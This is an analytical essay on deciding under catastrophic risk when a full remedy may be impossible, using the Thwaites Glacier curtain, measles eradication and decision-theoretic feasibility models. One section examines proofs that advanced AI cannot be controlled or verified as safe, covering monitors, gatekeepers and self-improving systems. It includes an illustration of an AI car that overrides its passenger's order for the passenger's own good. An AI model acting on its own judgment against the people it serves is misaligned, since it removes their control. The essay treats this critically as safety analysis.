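# Choosing under severe tail risk when it is uncertain whether the catastrophe can be prevented

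## The choice between a likely catastrophe and an uncertain remedy

A decision under severe tail risk is one in which the worst possible outcome is a catastrophe. The choice is hardest when the catastrophe is likely and the only complete remedy is very difficult, perhaps impossible. A decision-maker, such as a patient or a government, then has roughly three options: accept the risk, choose a modest remedy that works reliably but leaves most of the danger in place, or attempt the complete remedy knowing that it will probably fail. Decision theorists, economists, political philosophers and psychologists have studied how people make such choices and how they should.

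### The glacier and the curtain

Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica is about the size of Florida, and warm deep-ocean water is melting it from below. Its total collapse would raise the global sea level by an estimated 65 centimetres, according to NDTV Profit's *The Doomsday Glacier Is Melting*, and by about 3 metres in the long run if the wider ice sheet behind it followed. Each centimetre of sea-level rise exposes roughly six million more people to coastal flooding.

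Governments could accept that the sea will rise and let people leave low-lying coasts as it does. They could also build sea walls, which engineers understand well but which do not slow the loss of ice. Wolovick, Moore and Keefer (2023), in *The potential for stabilizing Amundsen Sea glaciers via underwater curtains*, cite estimates of $20–70 billion a year for coastal protection, and expect that communities unable to afford it will have to retreat.

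The full remedy would be to stop the collapse at its source. Keefer, Wolovick and Moore (2023), in *Feasibility of ice sheet conservation using seabed anchored curtains*, propose a flexible, buoyant curtain, fixed to the seabed, that would hold the deep warm water back from the ice. The version they describe is 80 kilometres long and would cost $40–80 billion to build and $1–2 billion a year to maintain. They judge that present-day technology can cope with the icebergs, the weather and the short working season. Siegert, Sevestre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding the polar regions from dangerous geoengineering*, examined the same idea and judged it infeasible and environmentally dangerous.

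Even a perfect curtain would address only the collapse. The seas would keep rising as the ocean warms and expands and as smaller glaciers melt, so some coasts would need walls anyway. Emissions cuts would not eliminate the problem either. Wolovick and colleagues cite modelling in which natural swings in the ocean pose a substantial risk of very rapid collapse even without further average warming.

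### Mitigation, tail risk and expected value

Mitigation, in the broad sense, is any action that lowers the probability or severity of a catastrophe. Climate scientists usually keep the word for emissions cuts and call sea walls "adaptation". In the broad sense, both the wall and the curtain are mitigation, because the wall makes a collapse less harmful and the curtain is meant to make it less likely.

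Tail risk is the risk of the worst outcomes in a probability distribution. "Tail" refers to severity, although many people take it to mean "rare". *Catastrophic Risk*, by Stefánsson, mentions Russian roulette with one loaded chamber out of six, where the chance of death is one in six. With five loaded chambers, death would still be the tail outcome, but its probability would be five in six.

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An even chance of losing 1,000 units of value or losing nothing has an expected value of −500. Stefánsson notes that under expected utility, which is a sum of the same form, cutting the probability of a catastrophe from 0.51 to 0.50 is worth exactly as much as cutting it from 0.01 to zero, which bothers some people. Expected-value reasoning gives no extra weight to eliminating a danger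 altogether, although one might think it should. It also has no special rule for catastrophes, which it treats as very bad outcomes weighted by their probability, like any others.

### When the attempt is worth making

Seven quantities describe the attempt at a full remedy.

- R, the catastrophe probability, is the chance of the catastrophe if nobody attempts the remedy.
- f, the feasibility probability, is the chance that the available means can reach the goal at all, whether the obstacle is physical, economic or political.
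- s, the success chance, is the chance that the attempt succeeds, given that the goal is feasible.
- k, the risk cut, is the fraction of the catastrophe probability that success removes.
- h, the backfire risk, is the catastrophe probability that the attempt itself adds.
- L, the loss, is the value that the catastrophe would destroy.
- c, the cost, is the value that people give up by making the attempt, in the same units as L.

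The attempt is worth making when

(f × s × k × R − h) × L > c

and no rival use of the resources does better.

The formula compares the chance of catastrophe with and without the attempt. Without the attempt, the chance is R. With it, the remedy works with probability f × s, which lowers the chance to (1 − k) × R. Otherwise the chance stays at R. Averaging the two cases gives R − f × s × k × R, and the backfire risk adds h. The difference between the chances with and without the attempt is the expression in brackets, and multiplying it by L converts the change in probability into value. The cost is incurred whether or not the attempt works.

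Suppose the catastrophe has an even chance of happening (R = 0.5). The goal has one chance in five of being feasible (f = 0.2), and if it is feasible, the attempt has one chance in four of succeeding (s = 0.25). Success would remove four-fifths of the risk (k = 0.8). The attempt's overall chance of success is f × s = 0.05. Multiplying by k gives 0.04, and multiplying by R gives 0.02, so the attempt lowers the probability of catastrophe from 50% to 48%. With L = 1,000 and no backfire risk, that reduction is worth 20 units, which is the most anyone should give up for it.

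A backfire risk of only 0.02 removes the whole gain, and at 0.03 the attempt does net harm even before counting its cost.

A reliable partial remedy may also compete for the same resources. If it costs the same as the attempt and cuts the catastrophe probability by 3 percentage points, it is worth 30 units, which is more than the attempt is worth. A cut of only 1 point is worth 10 units, which is less. Sea walls reduce the loss instead of the probability, but their value can be compared in the same units. With R at 0.5, a wall that reduces L by 6% saves 30 units on average, the same as a 3-point cut in probability.

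| Option | Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss | Gain before cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the risk | 0.50 | 500 | 0 |
| Attempt the full remedy, h = 0 | 0.48 | 480 | 20 |
| Attempt the full remedy, h = 0.02 | 0.50 | 500 | 0 |
| Partial remedy that cuts 3 points | 0.47 | 470 | 30 |
| Partial remedy that cuts 1 point | 0.49 | 490 | 10 |

If each option costs 15 units, the attempt without backfire has a net benefit of 5 units and the 3-point remedy has a net benefit of 15. The 1-point remedy has a net loss of 5, so accepting the risk would be better than buying it. If there is enough money for both the attempt and the 3-point remedy, and neither interferes with the other, there is no need to choose between them.

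Economists sometimes price safety without going through this chain. Pindyck (2013), in *Projects to Avoid Catastrophes*, asks what share of its consumption society should pay for a guarantee that a catastrophic fall in GDP will not happen. His calculation does not depend on how the guarantor removes the risk. In the terms above, f, s and k are all 1 and h is zero. This is a reasonable way to value guaranteed safety but a poor guide to the value of an attempt at it. In the example, the guarantee would be worth 500 units and the attempt is worth 20.

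The multiplication also relies on the unstated assumption that the remedy works equally well however great the danger turns out to be, which is often false. Suppose two conditions are equally likely. In the dangerous one, the catastrophe has a probability of 0.9 and success would remove 60% of it. In the mild one, the probability is 0.1 and success would remove all of it. R still averages 0.5 and k still averages 0.8, but the attempt now cuts the risk by 1.6 percentage points instead of 2. A glacier already committed to retreat would be such a case, because the retreat would make the collapse more likely and the curtain less useful.

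### Probable failure and large stakes

Marianne Hagen, who co-leads the curtain project, defends it in Geo News' *Scientists propose $80 billion undersea wall to protect Doomsday Glacier*: "Just because it is extremely difficult is not an excuse not to try." She is right that probable failure is not by itself a reason against trying. If the attempt in the example cost 5 units, it would return four times its cost on average while failing 19 times in 20, and backing it would not have been a bad choice even if it failed. But the same defence applies to almost any long shot, including those with an f of zero. The calculation still has to account for difficulty, which it does through f, s and c.

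Hagen also warns that the damages from inaction could run into trillions of dollars, while the curtain would cost perhaps $80 billion. This argument is weaker than it looks because it leaves out how much the curtain would reduce the probability of those damages. An illustrative loss of $2 trillion is 25 times the curtain's cost, but if the curtain cut the probability of that loss by 2 percentage points, it would be worth $40 billion, half its cost.

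So large stakes alone are not a reason to make the attempt. When the backfire risk exceeds the expected risk reduction, the bracket is negative and a larger L makes the attempt worse. A larger L also raises the value of every other way of preventing the same catastrophe. At equal cost, the partial remedy that cuts the risk by 3 points is better than the attempt that cuts it by 2, whether L is a thousand or a billion. High stakes can justify a higher cost when the bracket is positive and no other option does better. But when the possible loss has no known upper limit or the chance of success is tiny, this reasoning leads to conclusions that many people reject.

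### The inputs that people dispute

Hardly anyone in the argument over Thwaites disputes that a collapse would be very bad. They disagree about nearly everything else in the formula.

Even R is less clear than the headlines suggest. NASA (2026) announced that in some simulations Thwaites's contribution to sea level by the end of the century was as much as twice current projections. The underlying study also found a 60% probability that the glacier will lose its hold on the Mouginot Ridge, an underwater ridge that steadies it, by 2100. As Exame's *'Geleira do Apocalipse' pode elevar nível do mar duas vezes mais* (2026) explains, that figure holds for simulations in which tides push seawater under a band of ice 4 to 6 kilometres wide. Pairing 0.6 with a 65-centimetre loss in the formula would be a mistake, because coming off the ridge is not a collapse, and the same study has Thwaites adding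 at most 30 millimetres to sea level by 2100. R means little unless the event and date are specified, and glaciologists disagree about when a total collapse would happen, as The Week's *The plan to wall off the 'Doomsday' glacier* notes.

For some dangers, even a rough estimate of R is impossible. Stefánsson thinks scientists can calculate the probability of an asteroid impact with good confidence, but regards experts' probabilities of human extinction from artificial intelligence as guesses and questions whether it is prudent to base decisions on their exact values.

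The curtain's proponents and critics are estimating f and s for the same stretch of sea. Siegert and colleagues found that sea ice disrupted at least part of 56% of past research cruises to the region and kept 22% out altogether. Ships have reached one proposed curtain site near Thwaites only once in 40 years. This is good evidence that construction would be slow and expensive, but weaker evidence that f is near zero, because it comes from a handful of research vessels. A builder would order ships for the job, at about $500 million each by the critics' estimate. Wolovick and colleagues concede a political obstacle as well, which is that deployment would probably need unanimous consent under the Antarctic Treaty. An analyst can include this obstacle in either f or s, but including it in both would count it twice.

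The dispute over k is the most instructive because there is new evidence on it. John Moore, the glaciologist who first proposed the idea, says in Mongabay's *Scientists weigh giant sea curtain to shield doomsday glacier from melting* (2025) that "if you keep away the warm water, ice sheets are stable." *Mass Loss From Thwaites Glacier Continues Even Without Ocean Melting* (Williams, Trevers and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by switching off all ocean melting for 150 years in three ice-sheet models, a far more drastic change than any curtain could cause. The neighbouring Pine Island Glacier began gaining ice within seven years, but Thwaites kept losing ice in every run, apparently because it is still responding to a disturbance in the mid-twentieth century.

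Taken literally, Moore's claim fails for Thwaites in these models. But k could still be above zero, because the rate of loss fell over time in all the runs, and a remedy that turned a rapid collapse into a slow decline might prevent most of the harm people fear. Williams and colleagues did not model a curtain or forecast a collapse, and they held the present damage to the ice constant, so their runs could not show the ice shelf healing. Their results should lower k a great deal for someone who wants to restore the old glacier, and by less for someone who wants only to avoid the fastest collapse, though it is hard to say by how much.

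A barrier could contribute to h by diverting warm water towards other ice shelves. Wolovick and colleagues acknowledge that this happened in an ocean model of a much larger wall. Siegert and colleagues add damage to marine life and the risk that "bad actors" will use geoengineering as a pretext for not cutting emissions. Only some of these harms are backfire risks. Harm to fish and seabirds belongs in c, while diverted water belongs in h if it destabilises another glacier, as do delayed emissions cuts if they make a collapse more likely.

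Siegert and colleagues also think that the cost estimate is far too low. The upper estimate for the curtain is $1 billion per kilometre, whereas London's Thames Barrier cost the equivalent of $6.2 billion per kilometre, even though it was built in shallow water beside a major city. A rigid barrier with moving gates is a doubtful guide to the cost of a thin curtain, but the comparison suggests that the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

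Siegert and colleagues argue that even further research on the curtain would waste limited time and resources that should go to cutting emissions and to basic polar science. Wolovick and colleagues answer that once a rapid collapse is under way, the alternative to saving the ice will be sea walls for those who can pay and retreat for everyone else. They are right that emissions cuts would come too late to help at that point. Their answer is less relevant to the decision today, when the same scientists and ships could still be used for either curtain research or basic polar science. However, Wolovick and colleagues ask only for modelling, tank tests and small pilot projects in the short and medium term, so the cost at issue for now is a research budget rather than the $80 billion for a curtain.

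## Difficult, infeasible and impossible

Critics of the Thwaites curtain call it infeasible, while its proponents think it could be built with present-day technology. They disagree partly about ice and ships, and partly because "infeasible" is ambiguous. People say something "can't be done" when they mean any of several different things, each of which belongs in a different part of the calculation.

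### Four ways to say "it can't be done"

Measles is a good test case. Humans are the virus's only natural host, and the vaccine is cheap and works well, but measles spreads so easily that stopping it requires about 95% of people to be immune.

Eradicating measles by the end of the week is physically impossible, because some people are already incubating the virus and newly vaccinated people need about two weeks to become immune. No amount of money or goodwill would help, so f is zero. Logical impossibility is stricter. For example, nobody could destroy every copy of the virus and also keep a live sample in a freezer.

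Meeting a two-year deadline is physically possible, but health services would probably lack the vaccinators and refrigerated transport to reach every district in time, and many unvaccinated children live in war zones. The goal is infeasible with present resources, so f is close to zero for that deadline, though it would be higher for a later one.

Over twenty years, eradication might be possible but very expensive. Someone who calls it impossible for that reason means that the money should be spent elsewhere. That could well be right, but it is a claim about c and does not change f.

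Finally, there might be enough time, money and doses, but too many parents might refuse the vaccine even though each of them could consent.

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if people could bring it about, and they turn this into two tests. A goal fails the binary test if reaching it would conflict with a hard constraint, a limit that nobody can change, such as a law of logic or physics. On the scalar test, one goal is more feasible than another if an attempt at it would be more likely to succeed, given soft constraints such as budgets, institutions and customs, which hinder people but which people can alter. Eradicating measles by the weekend fails the binary test. Slower plans to eradicate it pass, but vary in how feasible they are given soft constraints such as parents' refusal to vaccinate.

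The two tests do not match f and s exactly. f is a probability partly because decision-makers often do not know whether a hard constraint applies, and it also covers goals that are merely beyond present means. Scalar feasibility measures the chance of success given an attempt, which is f × s. Two projects can have the same 5% chance for different reasons. One may depend on an unknown fact of nature that a cheap experiment could settle (f = 0.05, s = 1). The other may be known to be possible but very hard to carry out (f = 1, s = 0.05), so the experiment would waste money.

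Silva's *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* defends this account against four criticisms, including that the distinction between hard and soft constraints is false. The line between them does move. In 1950 no government could have produced a measles vaccine within a year, but doctors were using one within two decades. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith allow for this by asking what people could achieve over time as well as now. A more serious worry for a decision-maker is that the account describes feasibility from the outside, whereas *Making sense of feasibility constraints* argues that feasibility can guide action only if it is judged from the perspective of the agent who has to act. That seems right when the remedy may be impossible, because people cannot act on facts about feasibility that nobody knows.

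### "Won't" and "can't"

The parents who refuse the vaccine raise the question of whether people's predictable failure to meet a standard counts against the standard or against the people. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, points out that it may count only against the people. His example is Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the road because he is too lazy and selfish to deal with it properly. Bill can't bring himself to do better, but he is able to, and it would be silly of him to claim that his laziness excuses him. Estlund thinks the same would hold if every human being were like Bill.

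The political philosopher David Wiens disagrees, holding that a lack of motivation can limit what justice demands. In *Reply to Wiens*, Estlund (2015) defends the claim Wiens attacks, that people who can't bring themselves to do something may still be able to do it. Southwood thinks Estlund's objection fails as it stands, but that Estlund has what he needs to make a different one.

A planner can leave that dispute open. Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, grants that nobody is required to do what can't be done, and adds that he is defending principles of justice, not practical proposals. The minister, however, is making a practical proposal. If 10% of parents refuse and the vaccine protects 97% of the children who get it, about 87% will be immune, and measles will keep spreading even if the parents are wrong to refuse. So a planner has to predict what people will do, because people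 who reliably won't cooperate lower the chance of success just as a vaccine shortage would.

Planners should not treat their own unwillingness to act as something to predict. A government that calls eradication infeasible because it will not pay for it is presenting its own refusal as a forecast. It can try to forecast other governments' refusals, although this is hard when each government is waiting to see what the rest will do.

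### Options that may not be available

The list of options can introduce a similar mistake. Standard decision theory calculates the expected value of each action in a set on the assumption that the agent performs it. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, objects that this is reasonable only if the agent is certain to be able to perform every action on the list, an assumption he calls action omnipotence.

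Pollock's example is a choice between going to a movie and staying home with a book. He would enjoy the movie more, but he can get there only by bus, and there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. The chance of a strike matters to the decision, but it doesn't affect the expected value of going to the movie, because that value is an average over what happens if he does go.

The error can be very large when the stakes are catastrophic. In the worked example in the previous section, a successful remedy would cut the probability of catastrophe from 50% to 10%. If "carry out the remedy" is listed as an option, it is worth 400 units before cost, whereas "attempt the remedy" is worth 20.

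Pollock once favoured solving this problem by listing only attempts as options, but he came to think that this falls short because people sometimes cannot even try. If someone throws a wooden block into an incinerator in front of you and then asks you to paint it red, nothing you could do would count as trying. Your belief that the block is gone prevents you from trying, so you would be equally unable to try if the burning were a trick. By the same reasoning, an engineer who is certain that no curtain could work cannot try to build a working one. A false belief that a goal is impossible can therefore remove an option that would otherwise be available.

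Pollock's solution is to measure an action A by

P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(do nothing, given that one can try A)]

where P is probability and EV is expected value. Suppose the attempt in the example costs 15 units and there is a 60% chance, not already counted in f, that the builders will get permission to start. Trying has an expected value of −495: an expected loss of 480, plus the cost. Doing nothing has an expected value of −500. The difference is 5, and 60% of that is 3.

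The order of the steps matters because multiplying −495 by 0.6 without first subtracting the value of doing nothing would give −297, making an attempt that might never start look far better than one that was sure to start. Pollock shows that ranking actions by his measure is the same as ranking policies of the form "try to do A if you can try to do A". A policy can also include a fallback, such as "and otherwise build the sea wall". So doubt about whether an attempt can start is a weak reason to drop it, provided the fallback will still be available later.

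Brian Hedden reaches a different answer from a similar case, which *What are our options? (again)* quotes. Jane is hiking and comes to a fast, thigh-deep creek. She is able to ford it, and fording it would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. Hedden thinks she ought not to ford it. In *Options and the subjective ought* (2012), he concludes that an agent's options are the decisions the agent is able to make, and in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), he likewise argues that theories of practical rationality should evaluate decisions and not ordinary actions. On this view, Jane's option is "decide to ford the creek", and its value accounts for the chance that she gets halfway and falls.

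Pollock had already considered treating decisions as options and rejected the idea. He argues that a decision can have consequences that have nothing to do with whether the action is a good one, and that people often decide to do things they never get round to. This objection is fair for private choices but less persuasive for public ones. Suppose that the decision to build the curtain leads coastal cities to put off sea walls worth 4 units, whether or not construction ever starts. Pollock's measure still gives 3 for the curtain, while the decision as a whole is worth −1. The loss of the sea walls results from what the government does today, so Hedden's way of listing the options looks better here.

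It is doubtful how much of this counts against decision theory itself. *What are our options? (again)* argues that Hedden wrongly attributes the faulty definition of options to Richard Jeffrey and David Lewis, two of the theory's main figures. Pollock accepts that some theorists regard decision theory as pure mathematics that leaves open what the options are. But anyone who applies the theory has to specify them, and "prevent the catastrophe" should not be one of them.

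### What an impossibility proof establishes

A proof of impossibility would seem to end the discussion, because it would set f to zero. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, offers one for advanced AI. He asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence, and answers that it can't. His argument is spread over a long survey, but it comes down to roughly four premises:

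1. The case to consider is the worst one, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.
2. No kind of control over such a system gives people both safety and control with complete certainty.
3. A solution would require people to predict, verify and contain the system, and there are proofs that nobody can do these things perfectly.
4. Where extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety."

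Yampolskiy supports the second premise by distinguishing four kinds of control, which he illustrates with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls onto the shoulder. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would do them good. He argues that explicit control fails because an AI given the order "Disobey!" violates it whatever it does. Delegated control leaves people with no control, and implicit and aligned control trade safety against control.

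The "Disobey!" argument shows only that no system can obey every possible order, including contradictory ones, and a system doesn't need to do that to be safe. The point about delegation is more serious, since an AI that always knows better than its owners is not under their control in any ordinary sense. But the existence of a trade-off between safety and control does not show how much of either people would have to give up.

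The third premise has mathematical support, much of which goes back to Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The same limit applies to safety. A program that runs some computation and then does something forbidden is safe exactly when the computation never finishes, so a perfect safety checker would also solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

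The proof rules out only a checker that works for every program. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but show that engineers could build an infinite set of AIs that provably are. One method applies to any model that is certain to stop. A "judge" program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. This works by construction, but it assumes that someone has already written a judge that captures what people want, and Melo and colleagues admit that writing it is the main difficulty.

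*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) replies that restricting AI to finite machines helps only with one fixed system at a time. If the system can rewrite itself, no general method can determine in advance whether the next version will still be safe. This is a good objection to the hope of permanently certifying a self-improving AI. But Gumbau Mezquita proves only that nobody can verify such a system, and distinguishes this from the claim that the system is unsafe.

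Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who must decide which programs may run. If programs must never perform a forbidden action, watching them run will eventually expose every violator, but no checkable set of rules can certify every safe program. The gatekeeper can still use a list that admits only safe programs, though it will exclude some safe ones. Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs. About 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught all of them. The theorem's difficult cases arise when someone writes a program to defeat the gatekeeper.

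That is somewhat reassuring for ordinary software but much less so for a superintelligence, which might write such programs. Pérez-Acle gives no probability of harm for real AI systems, and none can be derived from his theorem.

At their strongest, the first three premises show that nobody can guarantee safety in the worst case. To conclude that "the problem has no solution", Yampolskiy also needs the fourth premise, a claim about what people should value that no theorem supports. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* uses the same standard, defining complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. A proof that the risk can never reach zero shows that k in the formula is less than 1, but k could still be above zero. The attempt in the earlier example had some value even though its success was not guaranteed. Yampolskiy also concludes that "we can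 make AI safer in proportion to our efforts", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that partial safety does not exist.

A better defence of the fourth premise is that small risks add up. A 1% chance of disaster every year becomes a 63% chance over a century. If a superintelligence is going to exist indefinitely, a safety method that nearly always works may only postpone the catastrophe. But this depends on the risk staying roughly constant. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never exceed 2%. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) uses this idea in its definition of safe self-improvement, which requires the chances of accepting a dangerous modification to add up to a finite total while the system goes on accepting useful ones without end. It proves that some arrangements can meet both conditions and others cannot,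 but this does not settle whether any real system could.

Certainty may also be the expensive part. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation in which a human and an AI try to agree on how good each outcome of a task would be. For one task, the number of messages that is enough for them to agree to within ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ, grows in proportion to

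D + 1/(ε²δ²)

where D is the number of possible states of the task. Halving the permitted probability of failure quadruples the second term, and at zero the formula gives no finite answer. D is a problem too, since a task with just 50 yes-or-no features has about a quadrillion states. Nayebi's result therefore belongs with the twenty-year measles campaign, as something possible but perhaps ruinously expensive. It is also optimistic, because it assumes that both parties are rational and want to agree.

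Yampolskiy thinks that researchers should prove the control problem is solvable before they spend resources on it, and that the burden of proof lies with the optimists. This rule is too strict for safety research. Without a proof either way, f lies between zero and one, and an attempt can be worth making even when f is low. Nobody had a proof that smallpox could be eradicated when the campaign against it began, and even when the World Health Assembly declared success in 1980, nobody had examined every person on Earth. The burden of proof makes more sense for the decision whether to build a superintelligence, where it falls on the people who would create the risk.

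An impossibility proof can be useful in that decision. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Richard Lipton, who thinks that proving one class of methods cannot solve a problem is a reason to look carefully outside that class. The theorems about AI apply to general systems that can rewrite themselves, and engineers could build narrow systems that cannot. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends limiting the autonomy, generality or intelligence of AI that performs safety-critical work. Its example is a self-driving car that outperforms every human driver but poses a negligible risk of loss of control because it can only drive. Yampolskiy similarly recommends a collection of powerful but narrow AIs in place of one general AI. That would give up some of the benefits of general AI, and it would work only if developers chose to hold back.

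## Estimating the chance of success and deciding when to stop

When nobody can prove whether a goal is reachable, a decision-maker still has to estimate f and s. This is fairly easy for routine work. A health service that has vaccinated a million children, for example, knows roughly what the next million will cost. But there is no such record for a remedy that nobody has built before, and reasonable estimates of what it would take can differ by a factor of a thousand. A decision-maker can still reason about such a problem, and the same reasoning later helps in deciding when to give up.

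### A model for problems of unknown difficulty

In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple model in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Each problem has a difficulty D, the amount of resources needed to solve it. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and nobody knows D beforehand. The model is meant for problems that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty they can't estimate even to within a factor of ten, such as designing an economical fusion reactor. As a rough test, there should be no amount X for which they would put the chance that D lies between X and 10X above 30%. Giving every child a laptop fails this test because people can estimate roughly what it would cost.

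The simplest way to express this ignorance is to treat D as log-uniform, which means that it is equally likely to lie in any two ranges that span the same multiple. D is then as likely to fall between 10 and 20 as between 1,000 and 2,000. Let x be the smallest plausible difficulty and y the largest. On a logarithmic scale, the plausible range has a width of log(y/x), and a budget of z covers log(z/x) of it. The chance of success is the fraction covered:

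chance of success by z = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

With x = 1 and y = 10,000, a budget of 10 units has a 25% chance of success, 100 units a 50% chance and 1,000 units a 75% chance. Every doubling of the budget adds about 7.5 percentage points, so the first 100 units raise the chance of success as much as the next 9,900.

This is the success chance s as a function of the budget. The s of 0.25 in the original worked example would correspond to spending 10 units here. The choice of y also affects f. If nobody could ever raise more than 10,000 units, a problem with a difficulty of a million counts as infeasible.

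The slope of the curve gives the chance that one extra unit brings success. Before any work starts, the chance that the unit spent at z will bring success is 1/(z × ln(y/x)), where ln is the natural logarithm. After z units without success, D must lie between z and y, and the chance becomes 1/(z × ln(y/z)). At z = 100 in the example, that is about 0.22%.

Someone who cannot name a plausible range might prefer a distribution with no built-in scale, which must be a power law. After z units of effort have failed, beliefs about the difficulty D then follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that D exceeds a larger amount m is (z/m)^α. A smaller α puts more probability on very hard cases. The next unit of effort succeeds with probability α/z. Fallenstein and Mennen had already proposed this distribution for the difficulty of building a general-purpose AI.

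In both versions, the chance that an extra unit of resources brings success is roughly inversely proportional to the resources already used, and a second factor represents how hard the problem seems. Cotton-Barratt thinks it may be easier to guess a plausible range than a value of α, which seems right, since few people have any intuition for a shape parameter. But naming a range requires the strong assumption that a feasible problem will certainly be solved by the time total resources reach y, the top of the range. The Pareto distribution has no such upper limit, and when α is 1 or less, the average difficulty is infinite.

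### When there may be no solution

Both versions assume that a solution exists. A reader of Cotton-Barratt's post asked how long he expected to practise a levitation spell from Harry Potter before it worked. Cotton-Barratt replied that the model assumes the goal is possible, and that people who doubt this should multiply the model's estimate by the probability that it is.

Failure should also lower that probability. Let F be the chance of success by z if the goal is feasible. Before work starts, there is a probability of fF that the goal is feasible and z units will achieve it, a probability of f(1 − F) that it is feasible but will take more, and a probability of 1 − f that it is infeasible. Failure rules out early success, which leaves a total of 1 − fF. The probability that the goal is feasible is now

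f(1 − F) / (1 − fF)

Suppose that f starts at 0.5, with x = 1 and y = 10,000 as before.

| Units spent without success | Probability that the goal is feasible | Chance of success in the next doubling | Average chance per unit in that doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 43% | 4.3% | 0.43% |
| 100 | 33% | 5.0% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 6.0% | 0.006% |
| 5,000 | 7% | 7.0% | 0.0014% |

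After 100 units of effort without success, the estimated probability that prevention is possible has fallen to a third, yet the next doubling of effort is more likely to succeed than the first was. Failure has ruled out the easier part of the difficulty range, so if a solution exists, each doubling covers a larger share of the range where it could still be. But the next doubling takes 100 units instead of one, and the chance of success per unit is about 75 times lower.

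The pessimistic reading of this table, based on the fourth column, is better supported than the optimistic reading based on the third, because the rise in the third column depends on the ceiling at 10,000. A Pareto distribution with α at about 0.15 has no ceiling but also gives a feasible goal a 50% chance of success by 100 units, so failure up to that point again lowers belief in feasibility to a third. The chance of success in the next doubling, however, drops from 5.0% to 3.3%. People who have no good reason to believe in a particular ceiling should not treat a long run of failure as a sign that they are getting close.

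### How far to trust these estimates

A flat curve cannot be exactly right, though in Cotton-Barratt's illustration it stays within about a factor of two of a more realistic one over the middle of the range. The estimate is also not very sensitive to errors in the ceiling, y. Raising y ten-thousandfold, from 10,000 to 100 million, lowers the chance of success in the doubling from 100 to 200 units from 5.0% to 2.2%.

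The model fits badly when people know specific facts about the problem. If part of the work is predictable and will cost 1,000 units, D must be above 1,000 and may well be close to it. If a slow, repetitive method would certainly work for 100,000 units, much of the probability is concentrated at that value. The Global Priorities Project post describes both cases. The Thwaites curtain looks like the first, since it would be very expensive to build even if every open question were resolved favourably. The model also gives every extra unit some chance of being the one that brings success, although nobody expects another $100 to solve fusion today.

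A more basic objection is that many remedies can partly succeed. A curtain that held back half the warm water might still be worth having. For such remedies, estimating how the reduction in risk, k, grows with spending makes more sense than looking for a single threshold.

Even so, the model is better than a single best guess at D, which can hide the value of a contribution as well as exaggerate it. Suppose an engineer estimates that a problem will take about 100 units. Other people are going to spend 90, and a donor is considering adding 20. On the engineer's figure, the donation turns certain failure into certain success. On the log-uniform model with f = 0.5, it has about a 1.1% chance of making the difference. If the others were going to spend only 50, the same donation would be worthless on the engineer's figure but would have a 1.8% chance of being decisive on the model.

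The average difficulty can also be misleading. In the example, the median difficulty of a feasible problem is 100 units, but the hardest cases raise the mean to about 1,086. A government with a budget of 500 units might give up because of the mean, even though it has a 67% chance of success if the goal is feasible.

In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt uses the model to derive a formula for the expected benefit of each extra dollar spent on research. The benefit is the value of success, times the current probability of feasibility divided by ln(y/z), times 1/z, which is largest for problems on which people have spent little. The formula therefore resembles a rule of thumb among charity evaluators, who multiply a problem's importance by its tractability and its neglectedness. It counts the value of causing a solution, but if someone else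 would have found the solution a few years later, the extra money only brings it forward.

### The stopping rule

A low chance of success per unit of effort is not in itself a reason to stop, because the prize may be large enough to justify continuing. Economists study this trade-off with "bandit" models, named after slot machines, in which someone repeatedly chooses between a safe option and a risky one whose quality they can learn only by trying it. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analyses a version in which a good risky option produces successes at random times and a bad one never produces any. The first success proves that the option is good, and until then each year of trying without one makes that slightly less likely.

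A remedy may need only one breakthrough. Let V be the value of that breakthrough, λ the rate at which it arrives if the goal is feasible, c the cost of a year's work and p the current probability that the goal is feasible. A short spell of work returns pλV a year on average and costs c a year, so it is worth doing as long as pλV is at least c. The project should stop when p falls to

c / (λV)

*Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) uses this cutoff as its benchmark for a single innovation that may not be feasible. Nothing except the breakthrough itself can raise p, so work that is not worth doing now will not become worth doing later, and there is no need to look further ahead than the next moment.

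Suppose V = 1,000, c = 5 and λ = 0.1, which means that a feasible goal takes ten years on average. The cutoff is 5/(0.1 × 1,000), or 5%. Going t years without success multiplies the odds that the goal is feasible by e^(−λt). For someone who starts with a belief of 50%, the odds have to fall from 1 to 1/19 to reach the cutoff, which takes ln(19)/0.1, or about 29 years. Someone who starts at 10% should stop after about seven and a half years, and someone who starts below 5% should not begin.

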